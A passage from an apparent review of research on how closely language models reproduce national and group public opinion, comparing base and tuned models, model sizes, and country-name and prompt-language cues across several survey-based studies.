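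These results don't rule out an effect from preference fine-tuning, however. Companies rarely publish their own preference data, which may contain larger differences in values than UltraFeedback does. Small differences could also add up if they always went in the same direction, and the distances Bhatia and colleagues calculated between paired responses don't show direction. They also never asked a model to take another outlook, so preference fine-tuning could have changed how well a model follows a cue to do so, even if it left the model's default responses unchanged.

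### Partisan structure inside one tuned model

If one-sided training mostly teaches a model to ignore cues, the knowledge behind the other outlooks should still be in the network. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for this knowledge by comparing the internal activations of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta tuned this model with SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, but not reinforcement learning.

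She used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave the base and tuned models 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where each fell along this direction. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.235 for the base model and 0.07 for the tuned model. The base model often continued a prompt in a partisan voice, while the tuned model listed arguments on both sides. Five internal features that respond to partisan policy talk were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one.

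Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. Her evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. When she artificially strengthened single policy features, the base model's text became partisan and the tuned model's stayed balanced. But at the same strength, those features push the activations only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as the full direction does. In her earlier work on the tuned model, pushing along the full direction made the text more partisan, although sometimes for the wrong party. Tuning therefore seems to have weakened the connection rather than cut it.

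## Comparisons across model sizes

Most of the models in the studies above have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the harm those studies found from tuning could be limited to small models. A larger model may have learned more about what people in a country think and may be better at using that information when prompted to. The widest test of this is SimBench, on which Hu and colleagues scored 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The benchmark measures how well a model predicts how a group of people answered multiple-choice questions.

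### How SimBench scores a model

SimBench combines 20 existing datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys, including GlobalOpinionQA, Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey. Others contain personality tests, gambles, jokes to rate, or dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Each test case pairs a question with a description of a group, and the target is the distribution of that group's real answers.

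The first of two sets has 7,167 cases and uses each dataset's whole pool of participants, such as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The second has 6,343 cases and covers narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, in five large surveys. For the second set, Hu and colleagues picked questions on which the groups differ most.

The score compares the model's error with the error of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

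S = 100 × [1 − TVD(people, model) / mean TVD(people, uniform guess)]

The mean in the denominator covers all cases in a dataset. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0 on average, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0. Base models are scored on the probabilities they assign to the answer letters, and tuned models on percentages they write out, because tuned models did far better that way.

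The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Its answers differed from the real ones by 0.191 on average, compared with 0.348 for a uniform guess. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below 0.

### Scores by size

The table shows the 13 pairs of base and tuned models in the results, plus the largest Llama, which has only a tuned score.

| | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
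| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 28.40 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
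| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |

The tuned model scored lower than its base model in all five pairs below 10 billion parameters. It scored higher in seven of the eight larger pairs, with OLMo 2 13B as the exception. The drop in score after tuning among small models is less pronounced on the narrower survey groups, which are more relevant to national opinion. On those groups, the base and tuned versions of Llama 8B and Gemma 4B tie, and only Qwen 3B and OLMo 7B are clearly worse after tuning.

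Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of size adds about the same number of points. The tuned Llama models fit this description well, gaining 5.3 points per doubling from 8B to 70B and 4.7 from 70B to 405B. The tuned Qwen models fit it less well, since they gain 14.4 points from 7B to 14B but only 2.9 per doubling from 14B to 72B. At that rate, a Qwen model would need more than 20 times as many parameters as the 72B model to reach Claude's score.

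Base models gain much less from increased size than tuned models do. From 3B to 72B, the Qwen base models improve by 4.5 points and the tuned ones by almost 40. The 70B Llama base model scores below the 8B one, and the 27B Gemma base model scores below the 12B one.

Compression may explain the Llama result. To save memory, Hu and colleagues ran the base models of around 70 billion parameters at 4-bit precision and the smaller ones at 8-bit. When they tested the effect of compression on a tuned 8B Llama, the error rose from 0.262 at full precision to 0.272 at 4-bit. That increase equals about three points on the score, roughly the gap between the two Llama base models. But a Qwen model's error barely rose in the same test, and the two Gemma models ran at the same precision, so compression can't explain all the results.

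Larger base models may contain more information about public opinion, but their letter probabilities reflect little of it. This is possibly because the prompt describes the model as a group of people that must choose one of the options, and base models haven't been trained to follow instructions like that. Tuning may let a large model use the information it has. A small tuned model may have too little information to use, or may be bad at writing sensible percentages.

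### Size, recipe and training stage

Models of the same size differ widely. At around 7 billion parameters, the tuned Qwen scores 6.36 and the tuned OLMo scores −21.36. At around 70 billion, the tuned Qwen is 11 points ahead of the tuned Llama. The 405B Llama has more than five times as many parameters as the largest Qwen but scores less than a point higher. Training data and tuning recipes evidently matter as much as several doublings in size.

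Centaur and Minitaur, versions of Llama 3.1 that other researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, show the same pattern. The 8B Minitaur scores 14.50, about ten points more than its base model and only two less than Meta's tuned 70B Llama. It also beats the 70B Centaur, which scores 8.54.

Hu and colleagues scored the separate training stages only for the OLMo 2 family. The final version of OLMo 2 adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

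| | Base | SFT | SFT and DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The score falls after SFT at every size. DPO lowers it further in the smallest model but raises it by 30 points in the 13B model and 8.5 points in the 32B model. The last stage changes it little. The drop from base to SFT is hard to interpret because the method of reading the answers also changes between those stages. The method is the same for SFT and DPO, and comparing those two stages contradicts the simple claim that preference fine-tuning makes models worse at matching populations. However, the models all come from one family, and the 13B SFT model scores so badly that part of its improvement after DPO could come from learning to produce usable percentages.

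Letting a model reason longer before answering had no clear effect on its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it had 4,000 tokens to reason with, while that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher reasoning setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points, and DeepSeek-V3's score hardly changed. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for the quick judgements people make in surveys.

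Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro (a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning), 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. This suggests that broad knowledge matters more than popularity with users. With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0 to 0.94, so the order of the benchmarks could easily be different in a larger sample.

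### Tuning helps where people agree

The averages hide a split between questions on which people mostly agree and questions on which they don't. Hu and colleagues measure disagreement by normalised entropy:

H(P) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and N is the number of options. The result is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly.

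The study grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers and calculated how much tuning changed the score in each group, across 13 pairs of models. Where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and disappeared near an entropy of 0.8. On the most divided questions, the base models scored higher than the tuned ones.

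For a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. Much of national opinion is more divided than that. In the GlobalOpinionQA question about democracy and the economy, 83% of Russians favoured the economy, compared with 41% of Americans and 49% of Turks. If all other answers count as one option, the entropy is about 0.66 for Russia and above 0.97 for the other two countries. This pattern suggests that tuning would tend to improve the match with Russia on this question and worsen it with the United States and Turkey.

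The correlation of −0.942 is between group averages, which are much less noisy than results for single questions. In a regression on individual questions, the dataset, the model and the amount of human disagreement together explain only 17% of the variation in error.

Base models' success on divided questions also doesn't show that they understand divided populations. Suppose one model always answers 50/50 to yes/no questions, and another always gives 80% to the majority side. Neither model's answers depend on the size of the majority. If the real split is 95/5, the first model is off by 0.45 and the second by 0.15. If it is 55/45, the first is off by 0.05 and the second by 0.25. The second model is closer when the split is more lopsided than 65/35, and the first is closer when it is more even, which resembles the overall pattern in SimBench. Since most base models in the study scored below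 16, where a uniform guess scores 0, some of their success on divided questions probably comes from giving flat answers to everything.

The data can't distinguish Hu and colleagues' mode-seeking explanation from others that make answers more one-sided. SFT could do it too.

### Two opposing effects of tuning

Tuning lowers the entropy of a model's own answers, and Hu and colleagues estimated how much that costs with a mediation analysis. This method splits the effect of tuning into a part that works through a chosen intermediate variable, here the model's entropy, and everything else. It uses two regressions:

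1. The first estimates how much tuning changes the entropy of the model's answers. It falls by 0.11.
2. The second estimates how the score depends on that entropy and on tuning. An extra unit of entropy goes with 15.60 more points, and tuning adds 6.46 points when entropy stays the same.

Both regressions control for human disagreement, the dataset and the model family. The indirect effect is −0.11 times 15.60, or −1.74 points using the unrounded coefficients. Adding the direct effect of +6.46 gives a total of +4.72 points. So on average, the tuned models gain more from other changes than they lose by becoming more one-sided.

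Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following, but it includes anything else that changes along with tuning, such as the switch to written percentages. The indirect effect averages over very different questions. More entropy brings a model closer to a population split 50/50 and further from one split 95/5, so a single slope of 15.60 can't represent both. On the divided questions that matter most here, the harm from lost entropy is probably larger than 1.74 points.

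Increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the trade-off. In Hu and colleagues' plot of scores against disagreement, the tuned 8B and 70B Llamas both lose their advantage as disagreement rises.

### The effect of naming a country

SimBench measures how well models match many kinds of groups, but it doesn't show how much a model's predictions improve when it is given one country instead of another. Its prompts for the American survey data describe the respondent as being from the United States, while the GlobalOpinionQA questions have no description. After adjusting for model and disagreement, the average error is 0.07 lower on the American survey than on GlobalOpinionQA. That could be because models know more about Americans, or because the prompt specified whom to predict.

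The published breakdown covers religion, politics, income, age and other characteristics but not country, although four of the five surveys in the narrower set include it. All five top models in that comparison did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse when predicting a specific group than when predicting the general population on the same question. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). Countries might be easier to predict, because people write about them so much, or harder, because they differ more. The questions were selected for large group differences, so these losses are also larger than they would be on an ordinary questionnaire.

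Researchers could test directly whether a model uses the country's name by asking it the same question for several countries and comparing each set of answers with opinion in every one of them. If its answers for Jordan match Brazilian opinion as closely as Jordanian opinion, it isn't using the name. A model that had learned only the average answer across countries would fail this test but could still get a respectable SimBench score.

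The newest models in SimBench date from the spring of 2025, so current models may be able to score higher than 40.80.

### Language cues in Gemma and OpenAI models

Three other studies use national surveys. The first, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025), examined whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of the people who speak it. It tested tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The prompts named no country.

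The researchers asked the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the interviews, instead of asking it the survey question directly. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for or against. The researchers calculated the share in favour for each of 35 topics, such as divorce or trust in the press, and correlated the ranking of the topics with their ranking in the World Values Survey and European Values Study. A model gets a perfect score if it ranks the topics correctly, even if all its percentages are too high.

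The models' highest scores were around 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate between 0.7 and 0.95, presumably because people nearly everywhere find some things, such as taking bribes, less acceptable than others. The comparison is rough because the models' scores are rank correlations and the country figures are ordinary correlations. Still, a survey of one country would usually predict another country's ranking much better than any of these models did.

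Rystrøm and colleagues related the scores to each model's results on language benchmarks, not to its number of parameters. For Gemma, higher capability went with a closer match in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the results depended on the language:

| OpenAI models | Coefficient for language capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | +0.089 | 0.10 |
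| Danish | +0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Gemma looks like the cleaner test of size, but its models differ in how they were trained. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model (distillation) and trained the 27B model on text in the usual way. Each family also has only three models, so one unusual model could produce or reverse a trend. For instance, GPT-4-turbo matched Portuguese speakers much better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but GPT-4o fell back to about GPT-3.5-turbo's level.

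The strongest predictor was how consistently a model answered reworded questions on the same topic (a coefficient of 0.62). All the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real respondents. The Gemma trend is therefore weaker evidence of local knowledge. In Portuguese, before any correction for consistency, the larger Gemma models came closer to Portugal and Brazil, but also to every other population in the comparison, including the United States, which would also happen if their answers were simply less random.

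The tilt toward American values is a somewhat better indicator, since noise should affect the match with both countries. In Dutch, the tilt shrank as Gemma's size increased, but size made no significant difference in English or Portuguese. In Danish, the smallest Gemma and the oldest OpenAI model had the tilt, and later models had less of it. Larger models may therefore respond more to a language associated with one country, though the evidence comes from two small languages.

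### Ten models and twenty countries

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted ten tuned models, five American and five Chinese, to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They gave the prompt in 20 languages and used 24 questions from Hofstede's values survey, which turns the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on six dimensions.

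The models' scores for all the countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. A country near the world average could therefore look well matched by accident. India had the smallest error for this reason. To correct for it, Sukiennik and colleagues defined a deviation ratio:

ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

A model that ignored the country name and always gave the real global average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain just above 1. The other 15 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so by this measure the models would on average have done better on those countries by answering with the global average. This reading relies on the published equation, but the accompanying text describes the numerator as the model's distance from the global average,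 which would measure something different.

The clustering may owe something to the arithmetic of the survey. Each dimension score has the form

D = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

where the Qs are the ratings on four questions and the rest are constants. A model that rates all four as "very important" gets exactly C, whatever country the prompt names. An average over many real people contains small differences between the questions, but a model that gives one whole-number rating for an "average person" will often give the same one several times.

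Sukiennik and colleagues call the relation between size and the deviation ratio "somewhat log-linear" but give no coefficient. The best of the ten models was GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It is the second smallest, listed at 9 billion parameters. Four of the sizes, including 1,750 billion for GPT-4, are estimates because the companies haven't published them. The models also come from six developers. These results are weak evidence about size in either direction, although GLM-4's result is consistent with the large differences between models of equal size in SimBench.

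### Five versions of GPT

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared successive OpenAI models, later adding GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They used ten questions from the World Values Survey and European Values Study that political scientists use to map countries on two axes. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular values. The two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers.

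Each model answered the ten questions in English, first as an average human being and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The measure is the distance on the map between the model's position and the country's, so a shorter distance means a closer match. All but the oldest model answered ten wordings of each prompt.

| | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that improved |
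|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the newest model's answers were no closer to those of the world's countries than the oldest model's. All five models gave answers near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt named a country, the match improved clearly from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, then changed little. The share of countries that improved showed no such jump, so the gain came from a larger improvement for the typical country rather than from improvement in more countries.

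The averages hide some large failures. Naming Jordan in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordanian opinion from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland increased its distance from Finnish opinion from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were almost exactly Finnish, and they must have moved at least 2.2 units when the prompt asked for a Finn. Even a newer model with good average results can therefore show high responsiveness with poor fidelity.

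Tao and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement after GPT-3.5 comes from size, because OpenAI changed the training data and the tuning between versions and hasn't published the sizes of the later ones. Their "GPT-3" is text-davinci-002, which Santurkar and colleagues counted as a tuned model, so the series doesn't start with an untuned model.

### Default match, responsiveness and fidelity

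Default answers show little sign of becoming more representative as models get larger. The GPT series shows no trend, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found that more recent models cluster near Western populations whatever their size. One would expect this if defaults come mainly from the opinions that training rewards, since a larger model can learn those just as well.

Responsiveness probably increases with model size, though these studies rarely measure it directly. The cleanest comparison is the persona experiment by Liu and colleagues, which gave the 7B and 70B Tülu 2 models the same tuning. When the assigned view was unusual for the persona's group, the 70B model supported it about 12 percentage points more often than the 7B model, both before and after DPO. The GPT results also suggest that responsiveness increases. If the distance between a model's answers and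 the target changes by some amount, the answers must have moved at least that far, so the average movement was at least 0.85 for each of the three newer models. For GPT-3 the minimum is only 0.28, although its answers may have moved much further in unhelpful directions.

Fidelity improves with size in tuned models, and SimBench provides the best evidence because it compares models within the same family. On the narrower survey groups, the average error of the tuned Llamas falls from 0.323 at 8B to 0.247 at 70B and 0.225 at 405B. But the larger models could be better at predicting how people in general answer such questions without being much better at predicting how Jordanians differ from Brazilians. Sukiennik and colleagues' results make that a serious possibility, since the models they tested, several of them large, gave similar answers for all 20 countries. A good test would be to ask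 the tuned Qwen2.5 models, which range from 3B to 72B, the same questions for many countries and check whether each model's answers fit the named country better than the others.

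## Country prompts and prompt language tested on deployed models

Researchers can ask survey questions of a deployed model, a finished model that a company offers to users, even if the company keeps its base version and size secret. These tests cover the models people use, most of which are larger than the models in the comparisons of base and tuned versions.

### One Anthropic model in 2023

Durmus and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a model that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. Most of the model's original training text was in English, and North Americans gave most of the human feedback, although some principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

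When the researchers asked a model the GlobalOpinionQA questions with no country or language cue, its answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named one of six countries, the answers became most similar to opinion in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country didn't make the answers most similar to the opinions of people who speak those languages. For example, when asked in Russian, the model still matched opinion in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe better than opinion in Russia.

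The country prompt succeeds overall but produces large errors on some individual questions. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. By default, the model gave this answer a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, so the model went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

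The most common answer among Russians was "morally acceptable", at 42.1%, but the model gave that option 0.5%. The ambiguity of "someone from Russia" doesn't excuse the mismatch. The model's written explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

Durmus and colleagues therefore warn that a closer match doesn't mean the model has a nuanced understanding of a country, and that country prompts can bring out harmful stereotypes. Asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. That matched the view of 57% of Turks, but one of the model's reasons was a stereotype, that deference to authority is still common in Turkey. When the researchers asked the same question in Turkish, the model took the other side and called free expression a basic human right.

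### Country name, language and sample answers

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested eight tuned models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 72B, on 144 World Values Survey questions. The study covered ten countries where the survey had used only one language, and took the translated questions from the official questionnaires. The first experiment suggests that a country's name is a much stronger cue than its language, but a later one suggests that the two are about equally useful.

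The models wrote a percentage for each option. Every prompt included five example questions with percentages to show the format. These percentages were random in four of the six conditions. The other two conditions used the target country's real figures as in-context examples. The score measures fidelity the same way as Santurkar and colleagues' score, with 1 as a perfect match. The table shows the average score over the eight models, multiplied by 100. On a question with four options, a gain of one point is equivalent to moving 3% of the answers by one option.

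| | Score with no cue | Language | Country name | Name and language | Name and real examples | Name, real examples and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 80.9 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +2.4 | +5.7 |
| China | 81.2 | +2.4 | +2.3 | +4.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Germany | 84.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Japan | 84.2 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +3.7 |
| South Korea | 84.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.3 |
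| Argentina | 86.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Uruguay | 86.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Chile | 88.1 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Average of all ten countries | 84.7 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +3.6 |

In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's tests, adding the country's language to a prompt usually helped, whatever cues the prompt already contained, raising the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Language alone did clearly better than the country name alone in Japan and Vietnam, but clearly worse in South Korea, Chile and Uruguay. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that language steers models more effectively than existing methods do.

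The country prompt and the prompt language seem to work largely independently. Together they raised the average score by 2.5 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains. Spanish helped least, and the researchers suggest that a model asked in Spanish may give the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries.

The averages don't show that the models responded differently to the two cues. In China, GPT-4 gained 3.7 points from the prompt language and 1.0 from the country name, while GPT-5 gained 2.5 from the language and 6.1 from the name. GPT-5 also gained more from the name in Germany, South Korea, Brazil and all three Spanish-speaking countries. Once the prompt named the country, switching to its language raised GPT-5's score by two points or more in Japan and Vietnam but lowered it in Brazil, Argentina and Chile. If newer models resemble GPT-5, the prompt language may matter less for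 them than the table suggests.

The task wording may explain why language worked here but failed in the earlier experiment. Liu, Kaneko and Chu told the models to base the percentages on how "humans may respond". In a Vietnamese prompt, "humans" could reasonably mean Vietnamese people. Durmus and colleagues' translated prompts contained only the question, so the language gave less of a cue to predict other people's answers.

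### Does a larger model use the country name better?

Liu, Kaneko and Chu also tested smaller versions of Qwen2.5 on China and Germany. With no cue, the score for China rose from 71.9 for the version with 0.5 billion parameters to 82.7 for the 72B version, and the score for Germany rose from 73.6 to 85.4. Naming the country in English changed the score by less than one point at every size.

The larger Qwen models were therefore better at predicting how people answer these questions, but they gained no more than the smaller ones from having the country named in the prompt. This is a reason to doubt that size alone improves a model's use of the country name. However, two countries are too few to settle the matter, and GPT-5 did gain a lot from the name.

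The language cue had a less consistent effect. Asking in Chinese lowered the match with China for the two smallest models and raised it for the four larger ones. Asking in German raised the match with Germany by 2.7 points at 72B but lowered it by 2.1 points at 7B and 1.3 points at 14B. Liu, Kaneko and Chu say that language steering works better on larger models, a claim that fits the Chinese results much better than the German ones.

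### Forecasting, role-play and the user's nationality

None of these scores shows how far the answers moved. A model could change most of its answers and still have almost the same score, if it improved on some questions and got worse on others. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured movement and improvement separately. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 countries and seven languages. They compared four prompts:

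1. **Language only.** The prompt contains the question in the country's language.
2. **User's country.** The prompt adds "I am from [country]", but doesn't ask the model to adapt its answer.
3. **Role-play.** The prompt tells the model to answer as if it were from the country.
4. **Forecast.** The prompt asks how the model thinks someone from the country would answer.

The starting point is the model's answer to the English question with no cue. The shift, which measures responsiveness, is the distance between this answer and the new one. The gain measures the change in fidelity:

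gain = d(starting answer, people) − d(new answer, people)

The distance d, which runs from 0 to 1, is the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and the TVD for the others. A positive gain means the model moved closer to the country's answers. Each table cell gives the shift and then the gain.

| | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.166 / +0.007 | 0.193 / +0.031 | 0.261 / +0.073 |
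| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.150 / +0.018 | 0.192 / +0.019 | 0.209 / +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 / +0.012 | 0.168 / +0.038 | 0.216 / +0.059 | 0.238 / +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 / −0.034 | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / +0.020 | 0.255 / +0.034 |

Country prompts clearly change all four models' answers, but most of the change doesn't bring them closer to the country's answers. The gain in closeness can be at most as large as the shift in the model's answers, and only if every change goes straight toward the country's answers. Under the forecast prompt, the average gain was only about a fifth of the average shift. Prompt language also changed the answers, but in three of the four models it moved them slightly away from those of the people who speak the language.

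Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and the researchers compared it with a country's whole distribution of answers. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that answers yes is still 0.4 away. Each model also answered each prompt only once per question and country, so part of the shift may be random variation between runs of the same prompt.

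Forecasting brought three of the four models closer to national opinion than role-play did. It was better for all 13 countries with GPT-5.4 and Gemini and for 11 with Qwen, but for only seven with Claude, whose average gain was the same under both prompts. This may be because forecasting means answering a factual question about other people, while role-play requires the model to set aside answers that tuning has taught it to give as its own. Forecasting had this advantage even though every prompt ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to the model's own view if unsure. Forecasting doesn't prevent stereotypes, though, since the prompt that produced the exaggerated Russian answer in 2023 also asked for a forecast.

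Gemini's scores deserve some caution because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions, and the averages leave out the rest. Most of the missing answers were refusals, which were especially common in Arabic.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for particular languages, and none forecast better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. On Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the Arabic model Jais's forecasts moved slightly away from local opinion (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's moved closer to it (+0.114). The comparison isn't fair to the regional models, since Jais has only 8 billion parameters, but it suggests that training in a country's language doesn't by itself make a model better at forecasting opinion there.

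### Combining the two cues

Wedgwood and colleagues wrote their country prompts in each country's own language. Their results therefore show the effect of adding a country's name to a prompt already in its language, but not the effect of translating a prompt that already names the country. Adding the name and a request to role-play raised the average shift from about 0.12 to 0.20 and turned a small loss into a gain of 0.03. The prompts for Britain, Kenya and the United States were in English, so the name was the only cue to the country.

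*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tests country personas and prompt language as separate cues for Chinese and American opinion, using models from both countries. On the World Values Survey, matching the prompt's language to the country helped models take on a persona from there, and personas steered models better toward the country that had not developed them. On a second questionnaire, about moral judgements, both cues worked better toward the model's own country, so it is hard to draw a general rule from where a model was made.

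Prompting in a country's language can also make a model exaggerate the wrong cultural differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) paired each of four societies with each of four languages, so that either could be changed while the other stayed fixed. The models predicted how appropriate people in each society would find various behaviours. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes led the models to predict larger differences between the societies, but these predictions were not consistently more accurate.

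The effect of combining the cues therefore seems to depend on the task. Adding the language cue usually helped when models wrote out percentages for a national population, but the effect was smaller and less reliable for GPT-5 than for the average model. Combining the cues is worth trying, but researchers should check the results against real answers from the country.

### Countries where steering fails or overshoots

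Country prompts seem to help most where a model's default answers are far from national opinion. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's results, China gained 4.7 points from the country name and prompt language together, while Chile, which started with the highest score, gained 1.3. In Wedgwood and colleagues' forecasts, Jordan gained the most in three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States.

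Qwen's answers moved away from national opinion in all three of those countries. About 40% of its answers there got worse and about a quarter improved. GPT-4o's results for Jordan and Finland in Tao and colleagues' study show the same contrast.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts far from a country has more room to improve. Wedgwood and colleagues also suggest that models represent each country only coarsely, which is enough to capture large, well-known differences but not small ones. The results by topic fit this explanation. Religion was the easiest topic for all four models, while trust in institutions was much harder. For example, GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report, and it predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less optimistic.

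*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports less favourable results for China. Luther and Brown told eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to answer Hofstede's values survey as an average person from one of six countries. Each model answered the survey 50 times per country, at the highest sampling temperature. Luther and Brown then averaged the answers, calculated the six dimension scores and compared these scores with the country's published ones.

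Adding up the distances for all six countries, seven of the eight models moved closer when the prompt named the country. The reduction ranged from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 25% for Mistral Large. Llama 3.1 405B moved 38% further away. (These percentages use the distance without a country name as the base; the published ones for models use the distance with it.)

The next table gives the average distance per dimension, in points. The last column counts the models whose answers were closer to the named country than to any of the other five.

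| | No country named | Country named | Models nearest to the named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.4 | 18.6 | 4 of 8 |
| India | 26.6 | 20.7 | 4 of 8 |
| Iran | 23.5 | 24.3 | 4 of 8 |
| Japan | 34.9 | 28.2 | 2 of 8 |
| China | 34.9 | 28.9 | 1 of 8 |
| France | 27.3 | 31.0 | 0 of 8 |

Luther and Brown report that the models had trouble matching opinion in Japan and China. The answers stayed far from opinion in both countries, but they improved more than the answers for the United States did. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Wedgwood and colleagues, who rank countries by how much the answers improve. The prompts for France and Iran made the match worse. When told to be French, all eight models gave answers closer to opinion in the United States than in France.

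In total, the answers were closest to those of the named country in 15 of 48 cases, compared with eight expected from guessing. The answers therefore reflect the named country to some extent, but much less than one would want from a simulated survey.

These distances are less reliable than they look, because each dimension score includes a constant that Luther and Brown chose. In their results, the highest and lowest model scores on every dimension average exactly 50. A single extreme answer can therefore shift all the scores on a dimension and change every distance from the real countries. For instance, Llama's indulgence score for France was 113 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100.

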